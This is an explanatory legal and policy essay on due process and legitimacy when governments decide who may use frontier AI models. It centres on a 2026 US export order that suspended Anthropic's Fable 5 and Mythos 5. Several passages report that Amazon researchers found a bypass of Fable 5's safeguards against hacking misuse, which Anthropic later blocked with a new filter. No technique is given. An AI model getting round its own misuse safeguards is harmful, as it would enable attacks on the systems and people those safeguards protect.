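# Due process and legitimacy when governments decide who may use frontier AI models

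## What fair procedure means when a government decides who may use an AI model

Due process is the principle that a government must follow fair procedures before it deprives a person of something the law protects. Courts developed it for trials and seizures of property, and in the twentieth century applied it to agencies' everyday decisions about licences, welfare payments and public jobs. In 2026 the question of fair procedure arose over access to AI models. Until then, the companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) decided who got early access to the strongest ones. Anthropic let a handful of partners use its Mythos cybersecurity model through a programme named Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak. In June the US government issued an export order against Anthropic. In July two people familiar with the matter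 told CNBC that officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Under Executive Order 14409, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies measure models' hacking ability on a classified benchmark and designate those that pass a threshold as covered frontier models. A developer may volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps to pick these organisations, which get the model before the public does. Trusted partners are therefore an access tier, a class of users allowed a model that others may not use or may use only later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration still had not released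 the framework for these arrangements.

### Three decisions and four parties

Governments make three separate decisions about a frontier AI model, and these are easily confused. Officials decide whether to restrict the model by testing it and comparing the result with a threshold. When the developer may release it depends on how long officials need to examine it and how fast defenders can patch their software. Who may use it in the meantime depends on each organisation's security, need and record.

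Different people hold the evidence on how dangerous a model is and on whether an organisation can be trusted with it. Anthropic can dispute a benchmark result, while a hospital chain can't but knows a great deal about its own security team. Publishing a hacking threshold might help attackers, which is a decent reason to classify the benchmark, but that risk doesn't justify hiding from the hospital what makes an organisation "trusted".

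Official denials also tend to address only part of the problem. A White House official told CNBC, in the same report, that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases from private companies, and Taft quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Taken at face value, both statements concern whether and when a developer may release a model, so the government could comply with them fully and still choose the early users.

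The parties affected by these decisions also differ. The developer is the easy case, since the government deals with it directly and it usually knows what the government wants. For a user that loses access, the right to a hearing depends a good deal on how the loss came about. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), six patients sought a hearing of their own after the government stripped their nursing home of its right to receive public payments. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they had no right to one because they remained eligible for care elsewhere and the government's action affected them only indirectly, according to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Ctr*. By that logic, a bank that loses a model because the government restricted its developer has no right to a hearing, while a bank that officials strike off a list by name has a much stronger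 argument for one.

An applicant wants access and has never had it. Most organisations in the country are potential applicants, and their legal position is the most contested. A foreign user generally cannot invoke the US Constitution unless it has property or a substantial presence in the United States, so any procedure it gets comes from statute or agency rules. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models even with foreign governments.

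### Four safeguards

Published criteria are tests for granting or refusing access that officials make public before applying them. They make favouritism harder, because outsiders can check whether those admitted met the criteria. They also let an organisation fix whatever would disqualify it before it applies. Notice means telling the affected party about a proposed decision, or one already made, in time for it to respond. This gives the party a chance to correct factual mistakes that only it can correct, such as an agency confusing a company with a subsidiary it sold two years ago.

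Reasons are the grounds for a decision, stated specifically enough for the applicant to answer them. An applicant can answer "your remote-access system had no second login step when we checked it in May" but not "did not meet security requirements." The main abuse that reasons prevent is pretext, where officials refuse a critic and let everyone assume a technical failing. An appeal is a review by someone other than the original decision-maker, inside the agency or in a court. It exists for cases where the official made a mistake and doesn't want to admit it. Appeals are weak without reasons, because an applicant who doesn't know the grounds for a refusal can only guess at what to appeal.

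The value of an appeal to a court depends on what the judge may review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, a judge can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious" or contrary to law. The judge checks whether the agency's reasoning connects the evidence to the result. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave the example of an agency that arbitrarily denies a farmer's loan application, in which case the court should direct the agency to grant the application or reconsider it. Ultra vires review (Latin for "beyond the powers") is much narrower, because the judge asks only whether the agency plainly exceeded its legal power.

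Suppose officials refuse a water company access to a model because they have confused it with a similarly named firm under sanctions. The company should win under arbitrary-and-capricious review, but it would lose under ultra vires review if the officials had the power to refuse water companies, because a mistaken decision can still be within their powers. This difference matters when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, either because Congress has exempted the programme or because the President made the decision personally. Ultra vires review may then be the only option left apart from constitutional claims.

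### What counts as a protected interest

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. A court therefore first considers what a person stands to lose, then whether the procedure was fair. Someone without a protected liberty or property interest at stake cannot use the Due Process Clause to demand any procedure, however poorly the decision was made, though other constitutional protections, such as free speech, still apply.

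The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A state university in Oshkosh, Wisconsin hired David Roth as an assistant professor for one academic year, then told him that it would not rehire him. It gave no reason, and its rules did not require one. Roth alleged that the university was punishing him for criticising its administration, and he asked for reasons and a hearing. The trial judge weighed Roth's interest in the job against the university's interest in acting summarily, and found for Roth. The Supreme Court reversed, five to three, because the nature of a person's interest determines whether they get any procedure, and its weight only helps determine how much. To have a property interest, a person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" that comes from an existing rule or understanding, such as a statute. Roth wanted the job, and perhaps had good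 grounds to expect it, but no rule promised it to him.

Roth's liberty claim also failed. The Court said the case would be different if the university had accused him of dishonesty or barred him from every state university in Wisconsin. The university had done neither, and he was as free as before to look for work elsewhere.

The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that a benefit is not a protected entitlement if officials have discretion to grant or deny it. The awkward consequence for access tiers is that officials take on constitutional duties when they bind themselves to criteria, and can avoid those duties by keeping their criteria to themselves. If the government published a rule that it shall admit any hospital that passes a given security audit, a hospital that passed would have something close to a property interest in access. Without a published rule,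 the hospital could only hope to be admitted. Similarly, officials who publicly call a company a security risk may owe it a chance to clear its name, but they probably do not if they silently leave it off the list.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Roth*, would have held that every citizen who applies for a government job is entitled to it unless the government can establish a reason for refusing. He answered the objection that this would swamp the agencies by saying that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". He thought few rejected applicants would ask for reasons, and that a summary procedure would be enough if many did. He conceded that a government determined to refuse someone might do so whatever the procedure, but he expected officials who may have to justify their decisions to be more careful and make fewer innocent mistakes.

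Marshall's argument is persuasive for teaching jobs. It is less persuasive for a model that can break into computer systems, because he was thinking of the burden of paperwork, and disclosing a real reason can do harm if it exposes an intelligence source. But many refusals will have more ordinary grounds, and his answer holds for those. The majority said it was deciding only whether the Constitution required reasons and hearings, not whether they would be wise, so it did not really disagree with him about good administration.

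### How much procedure

Where a protected interest exists, the governing case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more information. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back as the file said, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped, and he sued, arguing that the government owed him a full hearing before it cut him off, not just afterwards.

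The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that extra safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost on all three. He would receive back pay if he eventually won, so only the interim income was at stake. The decision rested mostly on medical reports, which doctors can explain well enough in writing. And hearings on demand for everyone would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the Court treated the first point much too lightly. After the payments stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure, their furniture was repossessed, and the whole family slept in one bed.

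Lawyers often cite *Mathews* to argue that due process is flexible and that the government may provide less of it, but Eldridge already had substantial protection. A statute set out the test for disability. The agency gave him notice and reasons before it acted, his representative could see the file, and he could ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review by a court. He had all four safeguards, and the dispute was over whether he was also entitled to a fifth, an evidentiary hearing before his benefits stopped.

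The balance reduces to a rule of thumb: a safeguard is worth having when the interest at stake, times the errors it prevents, exceeds its cost. If officials refuse *N* applicants, a safeguard lowers the share of mistaken refusals from *p* to *q*, each mistake costs the applicant *V*, and the safeguard costs *C* in all, then the safeguard pays for itself when

*N* × (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*

In an example with invented numbers, officials refuse 400 organisations early access to a model, and 25% of the refusals are mistakes. Giving each organisation notice, reasons and two weeks to reply in writing cuts that to 10%, which prevents 60 mistakes. If each mistake would have cost the organisation $200,000 in delayed security work, the benefit is $12 million. The process takes $5,000 of staff time per case, or $2 million in total, so it is easily worth the cost. An oral hearing with witnesses would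 add $20,000 per case, or $8 million, and prevent ten more mistakes, worth $2 million, so it would cost more than it saved.

Security risks can reverse the first answer. Suppose giving reasons might tip off an attacker and lead to a breach costing $500 million. If the written procedure comes out $10 million ahead before counting this risk, it stays worthwhile as long as the chance of such a breach is below 2%. This calculation doesn't establish the real chance, but officials would have to believe it is above 2% to justify refusing reasons on security grounds. The answer could differ between reasons that reveal intelligence and reasons that reveal only a missed form.

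The error rate is the hardest number to get. In *Mathews*, the two sides offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that were appealed. Claimants could add new medical evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. The Court concluded that such figures were relevant but not controlling in the case. The problem is worse for a list with no appeals, because its reversal rate is zero however often officials are wrong.

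The Court also said that cost alone should not decide. The rule of thumb counts only the applicant's loss from mistaken refusals, and leaves out losses to the public and mistaken admissions. A fuller version would account for cases where a hostile firm gains access because officials had to explain themselves too quickly.

### The applicant who never had access

Courts do this balancing only if there is a protected interest, which is hard for a first-time applicant to establish. Two federal appeals courts in the 1960s were generous on this point.

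Lola Hornsby applied to the city of Atlanta for a licence to run a liquor store. According to her complaint, she met every requirement on character and location, but the mayor and aldermen turned her down without giving a reason. She also alleged a system of "ward courtesy", under which licences went only to people the ward's aldermen approved. The city answered that a liquor licence is a privilege, which it could grant to one eligible applicant and refuse to another as it liked. Chief Judge Elbert Tuttle rejected that argument in the Fifth Circuit's *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964). He reasoned that writing the standards for a licence is legislation, but deciding whether a given person meets them is a judicial act, so that person must have notice and a fair hearing. The dangers of liquor did not excuse the city. He reasoned that high profits and strict limits together breed corruption, and that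 when officials favour a friend, "the injury to the public is much greater" than the injury to the rejected applicant.

Tuttle also said that if too many people qualify, the city should raise the standard or cap the number of licences by rule, not pick arbitrarily among the qualified. The remedy was the weak point. If Atlanta turned out to have no ascertainable standards, the trial court was to forbid it to refuse licences until it adopted some. Judge Warren Jones, dissenting, predicted a flood of applications that the city could not deny, and suggested freezing new licences instead. His objection is stronger for AI than it was for liquor, because a court order barring the government from refusing anyone early access to a model with serious hacking ability would be worse than an arbitrary list. But a freeze would shut out the defenders whom early access is meant to help.

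Scarcity was far more severe in the Second Circuit's *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968). The authority received about 90,000 applications a year for low-rent housing and could admit about 10,000 families. Thirty-one applicants sued, alleging that the authority did not publish most of its admission rules, followed no ascertainable standards, kept no waiting list, let every application lapse after two years, and often never told people it had found them ineligible. Some of the plaintiffs had been applying since 1961. The authority asked the court to dismiss the case at the start, and the judges refused. Birath's *Judicial Review of Public Housing Admissions* explains that they adopted the reasoning of *Hornsby* and held that selection among applicants must follow "ascertainable standards". Such standards would tell the plaintiffs how officials chose, though they could not get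 most of them an apartment. The authority could not easily call the requirement impractical, because federal rules already required it to use an objective scoring system in its federally aided projects.

Other courts agreed for a while. In *Barnett v. Lindsay*, which Batenhorst cites in a law-review article on welfare applicants, the judge reasoned that a person's right to benefits arises when the need defined by the statute is present, whether or not payments have begun. But the Fifth Circuit soon warned litigants not to read too much into *Hornsby*. In *Atlanta Bowling Center v. Allen* (1968), the judges called it "our now famed decision", noted that every unsuccessful aspirant relied on it, and described its requirements as the "minimal demands" of the Fourteenth Amendment.

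In *Roth*, the Supreme Court described property as protecting interests that a person "has already acquired". Taken alone, that description would defeat an applicant's claim. But the same opinion cites, with apparent approval, a 1926 case in which the Board of Tax Appeals had refused someone permission to practise before it. The Court in that case thought the Board's published eligibility rules gave the applicant a claim to notice and a hearing, even though the Board kept some discretion.

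The Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants, as distinct from people already receiving benefits, have a protected entitlement. In *Lyng*, a suit on behalf of some 2,500 Florida farmers who had missed out on cheap disaster loans, it said it had never held that applicants do, then decided the case on other grounds. Lower courts have continued to find such entitlements where the rules are specific enough. According to Past Paper Hero's summary of *Kapps v. Wing*, a 2005 case about help with home energy bills, the Second Circuit held that fixed eligibility criteria can give a qualified applicant a protected interest, and that officials must explain how they calculated an award.

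In *Hornsby* and *Holmes*, the lack of standards was itself the due process violation, but under *Roth* and *Castle Rock*, it means that the applicant has no protected interest to violate. An organisation left off the government's trusted-partner list today would cite the older two cases, but the government would cite the newer two and probably win.

The applicant does have one argument that the tenants in *Holmes* lacked. The housing authority was allocating its own apartments, whereas a frontier model belongs to a private company that may be willing to sell, so a government that refuses access may be blocking a private contract. The Court in *Roth* described liberty as including the right to contract. But an organisation that can still buy last month's model resembles Roth, who remained free to seek another job. The strength of the argument may depend on how far the public models lag behind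 the restricted one.

### What would make such decisions legitimate

The constitutional minimum may turn out to be no procedure at all, so showing that a decision is constitutional doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. Legitimacy covers three things. The first is lawful authority, which means that whoever decides has the legal power to do so. The second is impartial use of that power, which means applying the same relevant tests to friends, strangers and critics. The third is acceptance, which means that those who lose treat the decision as binding even though they still think it wrong.

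Officials can have authority without being impartial, and can be impartial without having authority. Atlanta's aldermen had clear authority under Georgia law to grant and refuse liquor licences, and if Hornsby's allegations were true, they used it to favour their friends. An official with no statutory power could allocate early access among hospitals by lottery, which would be impartial but unauthorised. The government's authority is especially hard to explain for the trusted-partner list, because the government describes its arrangement with developers as voluntary. A developer's consent may explain why the developer goes along with the government's choices, but it doesn't explain what power the government has over a bank or hospital that hasn't consented.

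Acceptance is the easiest of the three to misjudge. Researchers have studied whether people take adverse decisions better when the procedure is fair, but the absence of public complaint is poor evidence either way. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and a company that still hopes to get that status has good reason to keep quiet about how the government grants it.

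## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a frontier AI model for the first time, through a private letter to Anthropic. The order lasted 18 days and covered two models already on the market. Because the company and its customers lost something they had, they have a stronger claim to fair procedure than an applicant who was never granted access.

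### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mistakenly dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, when Anthropic released an earlier Mythos model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming and nobody objected.

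Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that Anthropic submitted and officials approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. So the government was vetting individual users of a frontier model by informal request before it issued any order.

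Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also rang officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

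Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic kept them running. HSF Kramer treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the export order, but Axios, like Herrera and Nolan, places the deadline before the order.

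The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply, and set no end date.

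A "foreign person" in export law is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered an engineer in Berlin, a Canadian on a work visa in California, and many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m. The shutdown interrupted an evaluation of the models by the UK's AI Security Institute.

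### Two accounts of the facts

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was formerly the administration's AI "czar", gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration issued the order "reluctantly" only after Amodei refused. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier clashes with the government, which included a dispute with the Pentagon that was already in court.

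Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that no AI company can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Both sides agree that before the letter went out, officials asked Anthropic to act and it kept the models up. They disagree about how much the officials explained and how serious the bypass was. The public technical evidence favours Anthropic on the second point, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company later reported that less capable models, including competitors', could do everything the Amazon report had described. It also said that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation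 had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

None of this fully answers Sacks. Someone who believes that Mythos is a weapon might see even a small hole in Fable's guardrails as a warning, even if what first got through it was unremarkable. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might apply. An incremental-risk test would restrict a model only if it gave adversaries something they couldn't already get elsewhere. A capability-based test would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else was available. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence under the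 first test but hardly any defence under the second. Hoefer's best argument for the capability-based test is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

A capability-based test should also cover competitors' models with similar abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That is at least a standard, but it would have been more useful if the administration had put it in writing before 9 June.

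Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the Fable bypass. If Semafor's source was right, the company was responding to only part of the reason for the order.

### Withdrawal in two stages

Anthropic technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The talks had reached an impasse by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked what standard the department had applied, when it had first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem,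 and who would decide whether to restore access.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and, in its complaint, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

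Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the gap as one week, but the letters are dated two weeks apart.) He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

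The first order had formally left Anthropic free to serve any American, but Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners. As a result, a company could regain access to Mythos 5 only if the annex listed it. A licence rule for foreigners had become a list of approved organisations, and Lutnick published no criteria for inclusion.

He withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June and quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company restored access on 1 July. Legion had dropped its suit by 31 July, according to its lawyers' comments in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

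### The two legal grounds

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that has military uses, normally by publishing rules and then deciding on individual licence applications. BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. No previous letter had covered all foreign nationals.

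Lutnick cited two provisions, and each supports part of what he did.

The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert plausibly fits that description. But the members of Congress pointed to 4817(b)(2), which they said requires Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies a technology as subject to control.

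Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review and none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That explains how BIS handles is-informed letters in general, but not why it could skip the process when a letter also relies on the emerging-technology provision.

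The second ground, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), does let BIS require a licence through an is-informed letter, but only when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave any reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that he named the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. The accounts probably differ because he repeated the risk defined in the regulation but left out the facts that made him think it was present.

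Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the public record gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But they found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that a list of hostile countries is easy to evade, because an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. That risk is a reason to check customers carefully, but a less convincing reason to put the same restrictions on a British bank as on the Russian army.

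### Is using a model remotely an export?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server in the United States. The order is lawful as applied to that engineer only if the exchange is an export of something that the Commerce Department controls.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. They are the natural target for an export rule, but ordinary users never receive them, so a rule about weights would mainly restrict Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including some of those needed to repair the safeguards.

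Export law can also apply when nothing crosses a border. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an American company shows restricted chip designs to a visiting Chinese engineer in Texas, the law treats that as sending the designs to China. If the engineer in Toronto moved to Texas, Commerce would have to show that the conversation with Fable "released" the model's technology.

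Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the meaning of "release" in detail. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees text on a screen and learns nothing directly about the weights, the design or the source code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also told cloud companies for years that renting out their computers was not an export. In January 2009 it answered a query about firms that let customers store data and run programs on remote machines (Bureau of Industry and Security 2009). Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud* summarises the opinion as placing the service outside the regulations as long as the provider doesn't itself export controlled software or technology.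 A 2011 opinion applied the same reasoning to deemed exports. In 2014 BIS considered online shops whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it, which is very close to what Anthropic sells (Bureau of Industry and Security 2014). Mayer Brown reads all three opinions as holding that such use is not an export.

The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown argues that such a bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power. The bill is some evidence for this reading, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that someone has questioned, and this one had not become law.

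Commerce has a better case than this history suggests. The old opinions dealt with computing capacity and ordinary business software, which do what the customer tells them to. Nobody in 2009 was asking about a service that could write the attack itself. The opinions were also advice on particular queries, and an agency can change its advice.

The strongest version of the argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone build or use hacking tools. An answer is released to the person who reads it, so this version avoids the problem over "release". If Anthropic couldn't reliably filter out the dangerous answers, Commerce might justify banning all foreign use as a precaution. The weakness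 is that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, he did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items they would help to make.

Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train another. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability that way, access does leak technology, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing it. The essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary programs, which exist as source code that people can read and object code that machines run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make access to a chatbot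 a deemed export when it doesn't make sharing object code one.

Commerce has a further problem with Fable because the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. If letting people use Fable released its technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to the general public since 9 June, and the exemption might apply. Commerce could argue that using a service doesn't disseminate the software, but it would then have to explain why using the service exports it. Mythos 5 doesn't raise this problem because only selected partners ever had access to it.

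Commerce would probably have won its claim over foreign employees with access to the weights, and it had a respectable argument about some dangerous outputs. Its claim over every foreign user of the running model was weak. Experts differed at the time. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

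### The safeguards Anthropic had

Measured by the four safeguards, Anthropic got a little notice, the outline of a reason, and almost nothing by way of criteria or appeal.

Commerce had published no test that Anthropic could have applied to Fable before launch. The government was already testing models before release, as Hoefer notes, but nobody had published a standard linking the results to restrictions. It also wasn't clear what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have given both sides a shared standard to argue from in June. But the developers are writing it, and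 its first criterion applies the incremental-risk test that favours them.

Anthropic had notice in the sense that officials called at 1 p.m., four hours and 21 minutes before the letter. That might be enough time to withdraw a model, but it is not enough to rebut a claim of danger, especially if, as Anthropic says, nobody had explained the claim.

An emergency can excuse short notice. If officials honestly believed that strangers could use Fable to attack banks or power grids, they were right to act on a Friday afternoon and debate the order later. Their conduct over the next two weeks is easier to criticize, because that excuse had weakened. A short written statement of the findings, with the sensitive parts removed, would have told Anthropic whether the complaint was about the bypass, China or both. The company learned a good deal in daily talks and fixed the problem it was told about,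 but officials who give their reasons only in private can change them from one day to the next.

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but instead it asked Lutnick to reconsider. Lutnick signed the original order, chose the exemptions and approved the withdrawal, so no independent official ever reviewed his decision. Anthropic could in theory have sued, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may work better than litigation, and cooperation was surely faster. Anthropic's concessions included commitments in its 30 June post to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for their research.

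### The safeguards Legion had

Legion got less notice, less explanation and less chance to respond. The letter was confidential and was not sent to customers, so a customer found out when the model stopped working. Anthropic, not the government, announced the order, and its statement was the only explanation most users had. Lutnick's instructions for getting a licence were for Anthropic, and a customer with no suspicious connections had nobody to prove that to.

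The Constitution probably did not entitle Legion to more. Like the nursing-home patients in *O'Bannon*, Legion lost a service because the government had acted against the provider, and it could still use Anthropic's older models. But it had two arguments that the patients lacked. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, and a contract is a more familiar kind of property than a place in a particular nursing home. The order also singled out foreign nationals as a class, which included Legion's Canadian developers, so the harm to the company was not entirely accidental. A judge might still have concluded that the government had restrained Anthropic and left Legion's contract alone.

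Perhaps for this reason, the claims that MLex describes in the suit are mostly about the government's authority. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, a claim that did not require it to first prove a right to a hearing. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

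The timing of a hearing also mattered more to Legion than to Eldridge, who stood to get back pay. Legion could not recover a lost fortnight, and it said that a company in its field could never catch up. The word "existential" was probably an exaggeration, since access returned eight days after Legion sued. But a review that comes after the model is restored does little for any customer that competes on having the newest tool.

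### Why no court ruled

Federal courts decide only live disputes. Legion had asked a judge to set the order aside and stop officials from enforcing it, but the order was no longer in effect after 30 June, seven days after Legion filed. By then, the government had not had to defend its reading of "export" to anyone.

Legion might have kept the case going, because a defendant usually can't end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing if it remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because its assurance that it would not relist him depended on the information it then had. Lutnick's withdrawal was similarly limited. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based it on the "diversion risks now presented"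 by the models. He conceded nothing there about 12 June and remains free to reach a different view of the risk later. But a small company that has its tools back has little reason to pay lawyers to settle a point of export law for everyone else. One of Legion's lawyers said afterwards that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

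The voluntary dismissal set no precedent. No court has decided whether a model is controlled technology, whether answering a foreigner's question exports it, whether a provision about military intelligence in particular countries can support a worldwide ban, or whether BIS had to consult other agencies first. BIS's old cloud opinions were still on its website at the end of June.

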